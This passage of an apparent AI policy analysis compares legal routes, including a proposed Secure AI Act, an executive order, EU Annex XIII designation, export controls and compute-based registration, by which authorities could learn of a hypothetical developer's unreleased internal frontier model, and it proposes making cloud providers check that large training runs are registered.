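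A positive result is therefore a good reason to apply a law to a model, but a negative result is a weaker reason to exempt it. The July break-in also shows that harm can happen during testing, but Warner's bill would require access only shortly before a model enters commerce.

### How an authority would find the example developer

The table shows whether each route could reach the example developer's internal model and how the authority would learn that it exists.

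| Route | Could it apply now? | How the authority would learn of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | No; the duties begin shortly before the model enters commerce | The developer would grant access and register the model before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the developer takes part and the model does well enough on the classified hacking test | The developer would have to approach the government |
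| Designation under Annex XIII | No, if all use is outside the EU; after an EU release, the compute presumption would apply anyway | The developer's notification, the Commission's monitoring or an alert from the scientific panel |
| Export controls | Possibly, if foreign employees or partners have access | A tip, intelligence work or contact with the developer |
| Hadfield's registration | No; it applies to models that developers want to deploy | The developer's registration, with checks by customers |

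Most of these routes depend on the developer coming forward or releasing something. The EU's scientific panel can examine a model whose weights are public, but it has little to examine if the company keeps the model internal. *Recital 113*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, relies on the panel's alerts and the AI Office's monitoring to find models whose providers have not notified the Commission.

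Export controls are the exception, and their legal basis may be stronger here than it was against Anthropic's customers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. If the example developer employed foreign researchers who worked directly with the weights, the Commerce Department could more plausibly require a licence. It would first have to learn of the model, perhaps from an employee or the cloud company that invested in the developer.

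A registration duty could close this gap if it covered internal models and began at a set amount of training compute. The example developer, whose model took 2×10^26 operations to train, would then have to register it before anyone knew what it could do. Hadfield's customer checks would not help enforce the duty because the developer has no customers, but a law could require cloud companies to check that their clients have registered any training run above the threshold. If the developer rented its chips from its investor, the investor would be well placed to notice the run. If the developer owned its chips, the seller would know how many it had bought but not what it had trained with them.
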